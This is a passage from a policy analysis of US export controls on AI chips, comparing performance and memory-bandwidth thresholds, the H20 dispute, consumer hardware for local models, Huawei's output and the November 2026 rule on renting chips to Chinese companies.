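Nvidia's chips rank differently depending on which column of the table below a regulator uses. Most of the figures come from IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), Somala, and *BIS Reverses Course* by the data-centre company Introl. The B300 is the top chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The B30A is a proposed version with about half the B300's performance, and President Trump declined to let Nvidia sell it to China. The B30A's row halves the B300's figures.

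| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | Memory, gigabytes | Peak 8-bit operations per byte read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 96 | 74 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 80 | 590 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 141 | 410 |
| B30A (estimated) | 27,000 | 4.0 | 144 | 560 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 8.0 | 288 | 560 |

Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, has eight stacks of the newest HBM, which by Ma and Patterson's figures would deliver about 16 terabytes a second.

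A rule that uses only TPP or only bandwidth will treat very different chips as equal. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 can generate text for one user about 40 percent faster. The H20 and B30A have the same bandwidth, but the B30A's TPP is 11 times higher.

TPP also depends on how many bits each number in the calculation uses. The B300's TPP is 54,000 for 4-bit operations, which the older chips cannot perform, and 36,000 for 8-bit operations. Using 8-bit operations also lowers the B30A's TPP from 27,000 to 18,000, which would put it below the 21,000 limit. IFP considers TPP misleading across chip generations because it treats operations of different precision as interchangeable, while developers still do much of their work in 8 bits. The H200 can also store weights in 4 bits and calculate in 8, which reduces memory traffic as much as on a newer chip.

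### The dispute over the H20

IFP and Somala wanted to restrict the H20 because they thought inference was a source of strategic capability, both when a model runs and when its output helps train the next one. Somala adds that a country with more inference chips could run more automated AI researchers, so a small lead might grow. The 1.3 million chips on order were worth about $16 billion, and IFP estimated they would more than double China's stock of H20s.

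Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* sets out the opposing argument without fully endorsing it. US controls had aimed to stop China from building frontier models while leaving its wider economy alone. Leicht regards the H20 as a deployment chip, because a country that could import only H20s would not have the chips to build a competitive frontier model. China's government planned to use AI throughout its economy, so a ban on deployment chips would look like an attempt to hold back Chinese growth. Beijing might respond with sabotage, limits on rare materials or earlier action against Taiwan. Exports would also keep Chinese companies using Nvidia's chips, which would delay the development of software for Huawei's.

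Supporters of a ban can reply that computing is partly interchangeable. If a Chinese company runs its chatbot on H20s, it can move its better chips, including smuggled ones, to training. Leicht accepts this but answers that limiting China's total computing would also limit its economy. Leicht also concedes that every imported H20 leaves China with another Huawei chip to sell abroad.

The two sides disagree partly because they worry about different harms. If the danger is that China builds the most capable model, the H20 contributes less than an H100 would. But if the danger is what a state does with models it already has, the H20 is no less dangerous for being a deployment chip. Leicht is right that a ban broadens the goal of policy, but any control on dangerous inference would have to do the same. A chip-level ban also cannot distinguish a hospital's AI agents from an intelligence service's.

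### Is "inference chip" a stable category?

The best-known evidence that the H20 can train large models comes from Tencent, the Chinese technology company, which published code with its Hunyuan-Large model in November 2024. The accompanying documentation said that Tencent had trained the model on H20s. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, checked the code for signs of the hardware and found that it used a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, and a networking feature that Nvidia reserves for data-centre products.

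These clues rule out AMD chips and ordinary graphics cards, but they don't distinguish an H20 from an H100 or A100. The main evidence is therefore the documentation, and IFP notes that the accompanying instructions cover only fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that adjusts an existing model. Tencent very probably did some training on H20s, but it is less certain that it used them for the main training run.

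IFP calculates that 2,700 H20s could have trained Tencent's Hunyuan-Large in four to nine months, depending on how efficiently Tencent used them. It estimates that the training took 3.5 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU's threshold for extra duties. The same number of H100s, which do arithmetic 6.7 times as fast, would take about three to six weeks. A company with 18,000 H20s could match that speed, at least on paper, so relying on H20s makes training more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

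The H100 and H200 are excellent training chips, but they also run a large share of the world's deployed models. Software can also change which chip is best for inference. Somala describes a DeepSeek technique that shrinks the key-value cache by more than 90 percent. With smaller caches, work on short and medium-length texts becomes more compute-bound, which favours the H100 over the H20. A rule that defined inference chips by their bandwidth would then be less accurate, even though the hardware had not changed.

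New designs could separate the two kinds of chip more clearly. In a data centre that divides the work as *SPAD* proposes, a decode chip needs high bandwidth and relatively little arithmetic, so it could have an even lower TPP than the H20 and still generate text quickly. The matching prefill chip would have fast arithmetic and less need for expensive memory. A rule written for one could easily miss the other, and the buyer would benefit most from having both.

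Some inference chips avoid HBM. The American companies Groq and Cerebras filled their processors with SRAM, a very fast on-chip memory. Ma and Patterson report that language models soon outgrew it, so both companies had to add external DRAM. Another possibility is high-bandwidth flash, which stacks the kind of memory used for permanent storage. One stack would hold 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as an HBM stack, and read data just as fast. Flash wears out if written to too often, so it suits weights, which stay the same, better than caches, which change with every token. The personal computer in *HyPAIC* would use such memory to run models with a trillion parameters.

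The January 2026 definition of total DRAM bandwidth does not mention SRAM or flash, which are other types of memory. A chip that kept its weights in flash could therefore generate text quickly while having a low total DRAM bandwidth. Arithmetic thresholds would still cover some chips that use SRAM or flash. Gupta and colleagues note that the revised US rules already cover Cerebras's wafer-sized accelerator.

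### Thresholds that could work

IFP proposed two ways to close the H20 gap. BIS could restrict data-centre AI chips with controlled HBM attached, or it could add memory bandwidth to the existing thresholds. The first option is simpler because it reuses a definition already in law. The second is easier to adjust and can cover GDDR as well as HBM. The table compares both options with the existing test and a broader one that would cover newer kinds of memory.

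| Threshold | Inference hardware it would miss | Other products it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| TPP and performance density | Chips with fast memory and slow arithmetic, such as the H20 | Training chips and some powerful graphics cards |
| Attached HBM in a data-centre AI chip | Chips that use GDDR, SRAM or flash | Older and weaker accelerators that businesses use for ordinary services |
| DRAM bandwidth above 3 terabytes a second | Chips that rely on SRAM or flash, and groups of slower chips | Accelerators for weather forecasting and physics simulations |
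| Bandwidth above 3 terabytes a second to any memory big enough to hold a useful model | Groups of slower chips | The same scientific accelerators, and eventually some personal computers |

The limit of 3 terabytes a second is only an example. It lies between the A100's 2 and the H100's 3.35, and it would have caught the H20 from the start. It would need regular revision, because Somala estimates that memory bandwidth grows about 1.6-fold every two years. At that rate, a product line with 1.9 terabytes a second would pass the limit in two years. Without the condition about memory size, a rule that counted SRAM could cover ordinary computers, because almost every modern processor contains some fast SRAM.

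Buyers can also get around a per-chip threshold by using more chips that fall below it. In IFP's figures for rented eight-chip servers, one with Nvidia's V100, which needs no export licence, provides 9 terabytes a second of bandwidth for $3.76 an hour, while one with the H200 provides 38.4 for $22.58. The V100 server gives about 40 percent more bandwidth per dollar, but it needs more electricity for the same bandwidth and has about a sixteenth of the H200 server's arithmetic speed, though IFP gives the two speeds at different precisions. Chips also have to communicate more when a large model is split over many old ones, which slows each answer. A bandwidth threshold would therefore make a large deployment slower and less convenient, but it could not cap its size.

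The most workable rule would cover any chip that exceeded a threshold for either arithmetic performance or memory bandwidth, counting the bandwidth of any large memory. Nvidia could not have avoided such a rule by reducing the H100's arithmetic performance while keeping its memory fast. The rule would cover most of the best hardware for running models, but also nearly all the best hardware for training them, and it would apply equally to harmless deployments. Officials would have to make any exception for harmless uses through licensing, relying on what they and sellers could learn about the buyer.

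## How much capable hardware lies beyond the reach of controls?

Even a threshold that covered every fast data-centre chip would miss three large supplies of hardware: ordinary computers, accelerators that companies already own, and chips that China makes for itself. Ordinary computers are useful mainly to small users, and the other two mainly to large ones.

### Fitting a model into a home computer

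A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in fast memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes. Some laptops and desktops have one large memory that all their processors share, and Apple's most expensive MacBook Pro has 128 gigabytes of it. Many open-weight models have hundreds of billions of weights, and at two bytes per weight they need several times as much memory as that MacBook has.

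Quantisation makes a model smaller but somewhat less accurate by storing each weight in fewer bits. Distillation trains a small model to imitate the output of a large one. In May 2025 DeepSeek released a distilled model with 8 billion weights. In data collected by Epoch AI, it scored 61 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading closed model, had scored 60 percent seven months earlier.

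Mixture-of-experts models must keep all their weights in memory but use only some of them for each token, so slow memory limits their speed less. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that a late-2024 MacBook Pro generates 8 to 12 tokens a second with an ordinary 70-billion-weight model, and 40 to 60 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which has 117 billion weights but uses 5.1 billion per token.

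DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model from April 2026, has 284 billion weights and uses 13 billion for each token. Whether it fits on the 128-gigabyte laptop depends on how its weights are stored:

| Storage per weight | Memory for the weights, gigabytes | Fits on the laptop? |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 568 | No |
| 8 bits | 284 | No |
| 4 bits | 142 | No |
| About 2 bits for most weights, 8 for the most sensitive | 80.8 | Yes |

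The last version leaves about 47 gigabytes of memory for the key-value cache and other programs. The newest MacBook Pro reads 614 gigabytes a second from memory, which would allow about 47 tokens a second even if every active weight took a full byte, though real speeds are lower.

The uncompressed model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The laptop version would score somewhat lower. Qwen3.6 27B, a smaller model from the same month, scored 46. It takes up 15 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits, so it fits on the gaming card too. In May 2024 the best open-weight model for a 128-gigabyte laptop scored 10.

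An ordinary server could run the uncompressed DeepSeek model without a graphics card. By Ma and Patterson's figures, 12 modules of standard memory would hold 768 gigabytes, enough for the model, and deliver about 610 gigabytes a second if the processor could read them all at once. The server could then generate at most about 23 tokens a second, though it would be slow to process long prompts. A rule that covered such servers would also cover much of the world's business computing.

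### How far behind is a home machine?

Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming card lagged behind the best models anywhere, using data up to August 2025. It assumed 4-bit weights and set aside about 7 gigabytes of memory for the cache and 2 for other software. That left room for about 40 billion weights on an RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. It then fitted one trend line to the best small models and another to the best models anywhere, and calculated the average time between the two lines.

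| Measure | What it tests | Average lag, months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mix of benchmarks | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 7.4 |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 |

The practical lag is probably longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI also allowed for only 8,000 tokens, while reasoning models could already average 20,000 tokens per answer. With a cache for 20,000 tokens, the same card has room for only about 25 billion weights. But Epoch AI left out heavier compression and methods that keep part of a model in the computer's ordinary memory. Either could shorten the lag a little, though with some loss of quality or speed.

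More recent measurements cover open-weight models of any size, including those too large for a home machine. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The measured gap also depends on whether developers can see the test. *How far behind are open models* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

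In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, was six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight hacking model when it was released in June, but CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged it significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

That level of skill could take much longer to reach a gaming card. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. Adding the four to seven months that AISI measured gives a total lag of about two years. Osman runs a company in this field and the forecast is only a guess, but it suggests that the 6-to-12-month figure is too short for agents that carry out long attacks.

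### Who benefits as models need less computing

Large users benefit from more efficient models too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how money spent on training becomes performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(spending))

Better hardware provides more computing for the same money, and better algorithms get more performance from the same computing. Over time, a given level of performance therefore costs less, so more people can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same budget also buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect. The performance effect lets the largest investors keep reaching new capabilities first, even as their old ones spread.

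The paper is about training, but its reasoning should apply to inference too, because the price of running a model at a given level of capability has also been falling.

The paper's figures also show that a hardware control might stop only a small part of the access effect. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy fell 200-fold, from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite research in which computing power per dollar doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. Over four years, those rates produce a 4-fold gain from hardware and a 40-fold gain from algorithms. An actor stuck with 2017 hardware would have missed only the 4-fold gain. The laptop comparison fits this pattern, since the best model's score rose from 10 to 47 while maximum memory stayed the same and bandwidth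 grew by about half.

The access effect limits how long a hardware control can delay someone, and the performance effect determines how useful the delay is. If large developers encounter a dangerous capability first, they can warn others and use their stronger models for defence, such as by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

Having a better model than the attacker doesn't protect equally well against every danger. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so greatly that even a much better model would not provide a good defence. Some tasks have a performance ceiling. Once a model can write a fraudulent email that convinces its target, a better model adds little, so small actors catch up. A developer can also end its own lead by releasing its model's weights.

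### What a home machine cannot do

Individuals and small gangs need little computing power, and in most cases they can already buy it in a shop. Sellers have no reason to suspect someone buying a laptop, so an end-use rule could not stop these buyers unless it covered ordinary computers.

But a home machine runs few copies of a model, and runs them slowly. Epoch AI cites tests of a recent Nvidia server rack in which each chip generated between 1,920 and 9,228 tokens a second, depending on the software. Each user received about 35 tokens a second, so one chip served between 55 and 264 users. A laptop that generates 50 tokens a second can serve one or two. By this rough comparison, which involves different models, replacing one data-centre chip would take between 40 and 190 laptops.

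Long tasks are especially difficult on a laptop. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that a MacBook Pro generates text 30 to 50 percent more slowly once the context exceeds about 10,000 tokens, and that the larger mixture-of-experts models become barely usable past 64,000. The earlier estimate of how many agents a data centre could run assumed 100,000 tokens per agent.

Home hardware could still support some sustained operations. The propaganda campaign in the earlier example needs about 5,800 tokens a second, which would take around 120 laptops, or fewer if each handled several short posts at once. A group that wanted to attack hundreds of companies would do better with rented or stolen accelerators, because its agents would work on long tasks.

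The argument that home machines are too slow is strongest for a state using AI across its intelligence services and for a developer running huge numbers of agents. Generating 23 million tokens a second to reason about a country's messages would take about 460,000 laptops. Such states and developers need data-centre chips, but they may already have them.

### Accelerators already sold

By January 2026 the world's AI companies had sold computing power equal to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. This counts each chip by its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The estimate is based on company accounts, analysts and press reports. It covers dedicated accelerators from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but not gaming cards or chips from smaller makers. For individual chip types,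 the upper end of the likely range is typically about twice the lower end.

Accelerators generally last several years, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that their exact lifetime is disputed. Nvidia released the V100 in 2017, and IFP still listed a rental price for it in 2025. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its total, because sales have grown so fast that older chips make up little of it.

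The same growth would make a rule on new chips more effective over time. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, the chips in use when a rule took effect would provide 40 percent of all AI computing after one year, 16 percent after two and about 6 percent after three. Old chips may fall behind even faster at running agents. The world's capacity for that work grew 4.6-fold in a year by an Epoch AI index that covers memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, while capacity for arithmetic alone grew 2.6-fold.

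A shrinking share of hardware beyond the reach of controls helps if the aim is to keep a rival from matching the largest data centres. It does much less to stop a particular dangerous use, because the number of chips that use needs doesn't depend on how many others exist. Of the H100-equivalents sold by January 2026, the 78 accelerators in the earlier hacking campaign are about one in 190,000, and the 23,000 chips in the surveillance example are 0.15 percent.

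Who owns the existing chips therefore matters more than how many there are. About 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle) provided around half of Nvidia's revenue from its main AI chips between 2023 and 2025. A government could regulate much of the existing hardware through a few such companies. But an export licence does not cover chips that stay with their owner, such as those a developer uses to run its own agents.

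If China's 10 percent share also applied to the January 2026 total, China would have had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 65 times as many as the surveillance example needs. Chinese companies use those chips for chatbots, training and other business, but the government could presumably take over some of them.

### Chips made in China

China can also add to its stock without buying chips from abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 1.5 million of its Ascend accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Some of these chips contain smuggled memory. The last column below converts the chips' combined memory bandwidth into the equivalent number of H100s.

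| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | Bandwidth per chip, terabytes a second | H100s with the same total bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory instead of HBM | 1.6 | 360,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 3.2 | 410,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Mostly Chinese HBM | 4.0 | 380,000 |

By arithmetic speed, Epoch AI puts the total at 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia.

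Earlier estimates of Huawei's output were much lower. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. In December, McGuire assumed 800,000 Huawei chips for 2025, a deliberately aggressive number that is now Epoch AI's main estimate. Even at that number, McGuire calculated that Huawei would produce only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, because its chips were much weaker.

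The most immediate limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the US controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of its share in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on Chinese manufacturers, chiefly CXMT. Epoch AI's estimate assumes there will be enough Chinese-made HBM for 240,000 chips in 2026. But *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer was mass-producing HBM by late November, and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. The 240,000 figure may therefore be too high, or Huawei may have another supplier.

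Prices also point to a shortage. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Huawei had raised the price of an Ascend 950DT card by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than $37,000. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, which would give the chip as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At the higher price, it provides about half as much.

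Manufacturing limits the arithmetic speed of each chip. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's newest processors, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. It fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, Nvidia's manufacturer in Taiwan. If Huawei can use only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects it to produce around one million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. In a very optimistic scenario, the figure is 12 to 18 million in 2030. These limits come mainly from list-based controls on memory and chipmaking equipment, not from rules about how anyone uses the finished chips.

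Huawei's disadvantage is smaller in inference than in training. The 950DT does 8-bit arithmetic half as fast as an H100 but reads memory about 20 percent faster, which suits decode and agents with long contexts. The 950PR is designed for prefill, where its slower memory matters less. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that Huawei plans to release the 950's successor in early 2027 with a memory bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for Nvidia's B300.

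Software is a bigger obstacle to training on Huawei's Ascend chips than to inference. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. A control aimed at dangerous deployment therefore has less leverage over China than one aimed at training.

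One Huawei site already has more than enough hardware for the surveillance example. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, all of it from Ascend chips. On paper, the site could run about a million of the agents in the earlier estimate, even though it has only 7 percent of the computing power of the largest American AI data centre.

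Foreign controls could limit the total scale of AI use in China but couldn't prevent a particular programme that the government prioritised. The effect on scale may still be large. McGuire calculates that importing three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. Without such imports, an intelligence service would have to compete with companies and other agencies for a smaller supply.

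A state with no chip industry is more exposed to controls. McGuire doubts that Huawei can make enough chips to equip large data centres both in China and abroad, so such a state would probably have to buy or rent American hardware if it wanted AI on a similar scale.

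## What do present end-use rules on AI chips cover, and do they reach rented chips?

The United States has several end-use rules that could apply to AI chips, but until November 2026 they barely affected rentals. A company that cannot buy American chips may still be able to rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country, which involves no shipment that customs officers could stop.

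### The rules before November 2026

Most of these rules began as controls on weapons programmes. Whether they apply depends on what the computing is for, and nearly all of them don't distinguish between training a model and running one. In the table, "embargoed countries" means Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

| Rule | Who needs a licence | Does it cover running a model? |
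|---|---|---|
| Weapons (§§ 744.2 to 744.4) | Exporters who know that an item will help someone make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or certain missiles and drones | Yes, if the model helps with the weapon |
| Military use (§ 744.21) | Exporters who know that certain goods are for a military use or user in China or a few other countries | Yes, if the armed forces run it or it supports military equipment |
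| Military intelligence (§ 744.22) | Exporters who know that any item is for the intelligence branch of the armed forces in China, Russia or some other countries | Yes |
| Supercomputers (§ 744.23) | Exporters who know that a chip is for a supercomputer in an embargoed country | Yes |
| Company headquarters (§ 744.23) | Exporters of advanced AI chips to companies from embargoed countries, even when the chips go elsewhere | Yes |
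| Support by US persons (§ 744.6) | Americans who know that their work may assist weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence | Yes, including as a service |
| Guidance of May 2025 | Suppliers who know that a cloud company will train models for weapons or military intelligence on behalf of companies from embargoed countries | It mentions only training |

On paper, the law already covers many dangerous deployments. If an exporter knows that a laboratory wants a server to run a model that will help design a nerve agent, the exporter needs a licence, even for a server with ordinary chips. But the exporter usually sells to a cloud company or a reseller and never hears about the laboratory.

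The supercomputer rule is easier to apply because it depends mainly on the machine. BIS introduced it in October 2022, together with limits on the activities of US persons (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly a hall 20 metres long, 12 metres wide and 5 metres high. It applies whether the machine trains models, runs them or forecasts the weather. But the machine has to be in an embargoed country, so a Chinese company can use a supercomputer in Malaysia without triggering the rule.

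The rule on US persons comes closest to covering dangerous deployment through the cloud. It applies to American citizens and companies anywhere, and to anyone inside the United States. They need a licence for any service they know may assist, for example, a biological weapons programme or a Chinese military-intelligence agency. The rule applies even if no chip crosses a border, so an American cloud company would need a licence to knowingly run a model for such an agency on servers in Virginia. A foreign cloud company would not need one if no US persons were involved.

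On 13 May 2025 BIS published guidance on how these rules applied to AI. It warned that suppliers might need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign cloud company in the circumstances described in the table. It gave similar warnings about chips already abroad whose use later changed and about services by US persons. The older rules still covered running a model for the same purposes, but a cloud company that read only the guidance could easily overlook a customer who downloaded a finished model and rented chips to run it.

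The headquarters rule dates from November 2023. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) reports that an announcement about a different rule had confused the industry, so BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the headquarters rule still applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. But a server maker didn't need a licence under this rule to ship H100s to a Malaysian data centre that would rent them to a Chinese company.

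### The terms for selling H200s to China

The United States also loosened its controls on sales to China itself. In January 2026, chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X became eligible for case-by-case review. BIS (2026) set several conditions, one of which limited the volume going to China to half of what American customers bought.

BIS also requires that the chips be used for non-military purposes and that the Chinese recipient check its customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant must list remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

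These terms cover both running and training models and, unusually, they also cover the people who will rent the chips after delivery. They are hard to enforce. A cloud company's customers change constantly, but the applicant submits its customer list before it receives the licence. The laboratory can determine what the chips are capable of, but BIS needs another source of information to find out whether a customer in Shanghai is buying computing time for the army.

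### Why renting was not exporting

BIS traditionally held that an export required something to leave the country, such as a machine, software or controlled technical knowledge. When a customer in Beijing sends data to a server in Malaysia and receives an answer, the chip stays in Malaysia. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of software, so a company could let foreigners use a program on its American server as long as they could not download it or obtain its code.

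That position mattered less in 2009, when BIS had no special controls on AI chips. After 2022, it meant that a Chinese developer could lawfully rent chips that no one could ship to it without a licence. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation that found giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. Parekh objects to calling this a back door, because most of it was a system the US government had chosen.

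Nvidia itself had reportedly begun to limit overseas rentals of its chips to Chinese companies. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) described a quota that required the company's cloud partners to have 51 percent non-Chinese business. A percentage limit still allows large Chinese deployments. If the quota applied to chips, a data centre with 10,000 B300s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, about 22 times what the government's later rule allows without a licence.

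### Plans to identify cloud customers

Instead of restricting the chips, the government could make cloud companies find out who was using them. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, because hackers had been renting American servers for attacks and leaving before investigators could trace them.

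A rule the department proposed in January 2024 would have required cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and contact details, verify who the customer was and establish who owned it. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same. The department could also have barred particular people, or people in particular countries, from opening accounts.

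The proposal's separate section on AI came from an order by President Biden. It would have required a cloud company to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity, but not when a customer ran such a model. The identity checks would have applied to both, however little computing the customer rented. They might therefore have helped against the hacking group in the earlier example, which needs 78 accelerators for three months and would prefer to remain anonymous. But criminals can use stolen identities and front companies, and the checks would not have covered independent foreign cloud companies. The department had not adopted the proposal when Biden left office.

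In its last week the Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), included a new control on the weights of some advanced closed models. This would have mattered for deployment because nobody can run a model without its weights. But the government never enforced the rule. In November 2026 BIS formally withdrew it and removed the list entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster.

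### How the November 2026 rule works

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as § 744.24 of the export regulations. It restricts rentals indirectly, by controlling the chips that go into the data centre. A supplier needs a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies from embargoed countries. The rule narrows BIS's old position that renting is not exporting, but does not fully reverse it. Wiley's account of the rule is more precise than AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary that describes it as treating remote access as an export.

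Suppose a server maker wants to sell 2,000 H200s to a data centre in Japan, which plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese video game company. Those 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, which is over the limit of 12 million, so the server maker needs a licence. If the data centre planned to rent only 500 to Chinese companies, the total would be 7.9 million, and the sale could go ahead without a licence. The licence requirement depends on the data centre's business as a whole, so in the first case it would seem to cover all 2,000 chips, including those for Japanese customers.

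A customer counts as coming from an embargoed country if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered there. The supplier's knowledge has its usual meaning in export law. Under the older catch-all rules, a supplier could generally trust a customer unless there was a red flag. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) goes further, requiring data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including indirect owners.

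Lawyers had already been telling data centres to do some of this. Morgan Lewis wrote in *Key US export controls considerations for global data center projects* (February 2026) that the government expected data centres to carry out due diligence in exchange for access to controlled chips.

The table converts the 12,000,000 limit into current chips, using the figures given earlier for each one.

| Chip | Number that reaches the limit | Servers with eight chips each | Total memory bandwidth, terabytes a second |
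|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 758 | 95 | 2,540 |
| H200 | 758 | 95 | 3,640 |
| B300 | 222 | 28 | 1,780 |

Nvidia also sells racks of 72 linked chips, and about three racks of B300s would reach the limit. By the earlier estimate, a cluster of this size could run at least 10,000 agents. A customer who wants many agents would do better with older chips, because 758 H200s read memory about twice as fast in total as 222 B300s. Fewer B300s are needed to reach the limit because TPP counts their fast 4-bit arithmetic.

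The rule also appears to repeat an earlier gap by leaving out the H20. Morrison Foerster notes that it covers chips in the existing list entries for advanced computing, which did not include the H20. Unless BIS restricts the H20 separately, as it did for sales to China, a data centre in a third country could apparently rent any number of H20s to Chinese companies.

An operator can't avoid the limit simply by splitting one data centre into several buildings. The rule counts "linked" data centres together if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether BIS might count them together, and whether to keep Chinese customers' computing separate from other customers'.

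Chips can also change hands or purposes after delivery. If a data centre starts renting a significant amount of computing to Chinese companies a year after the chips were delivered, its owner or operator needs a licence then, even if it had no part in the purchase. Older end-use rules depended on what the exporter knew on the day of shipment. The licence requirement partly solves that problem, but BIS still has to find out that the customers have changed.

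Data centres that already had such customers received 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions", which presumably means they could lose access to new chips. That would worry a company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, but perhaps not a small operator with no plans to expand.

### Exemptions and the five-country list

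The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the posts a social media company shows each user. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. This exemption is the clearest case in which the rule depends on what the chips compute. A Chinese social media company could rent thousands of chips to recommend videos without its provider needing a licence, but the provider would need one if the same chips ran a chatbot.

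Such a company might say its chips were for recommendations and then use some of them for other models. The exemption also fits poorly with BIS's concern about disinformation, because a recommender system can determine how many people see a piece of propaganda.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion to forbidden buyers. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. The requirement applies regardless of what the buyer will do with the chips, so it is not an end-use control, but it gives officials a chance to ask about a data centre's customers before it opens. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, which are monthly according to Stan (2026), *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data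 centres*. The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia must still comply with the limit on Chinese customers.

### A rule for training that also covers running

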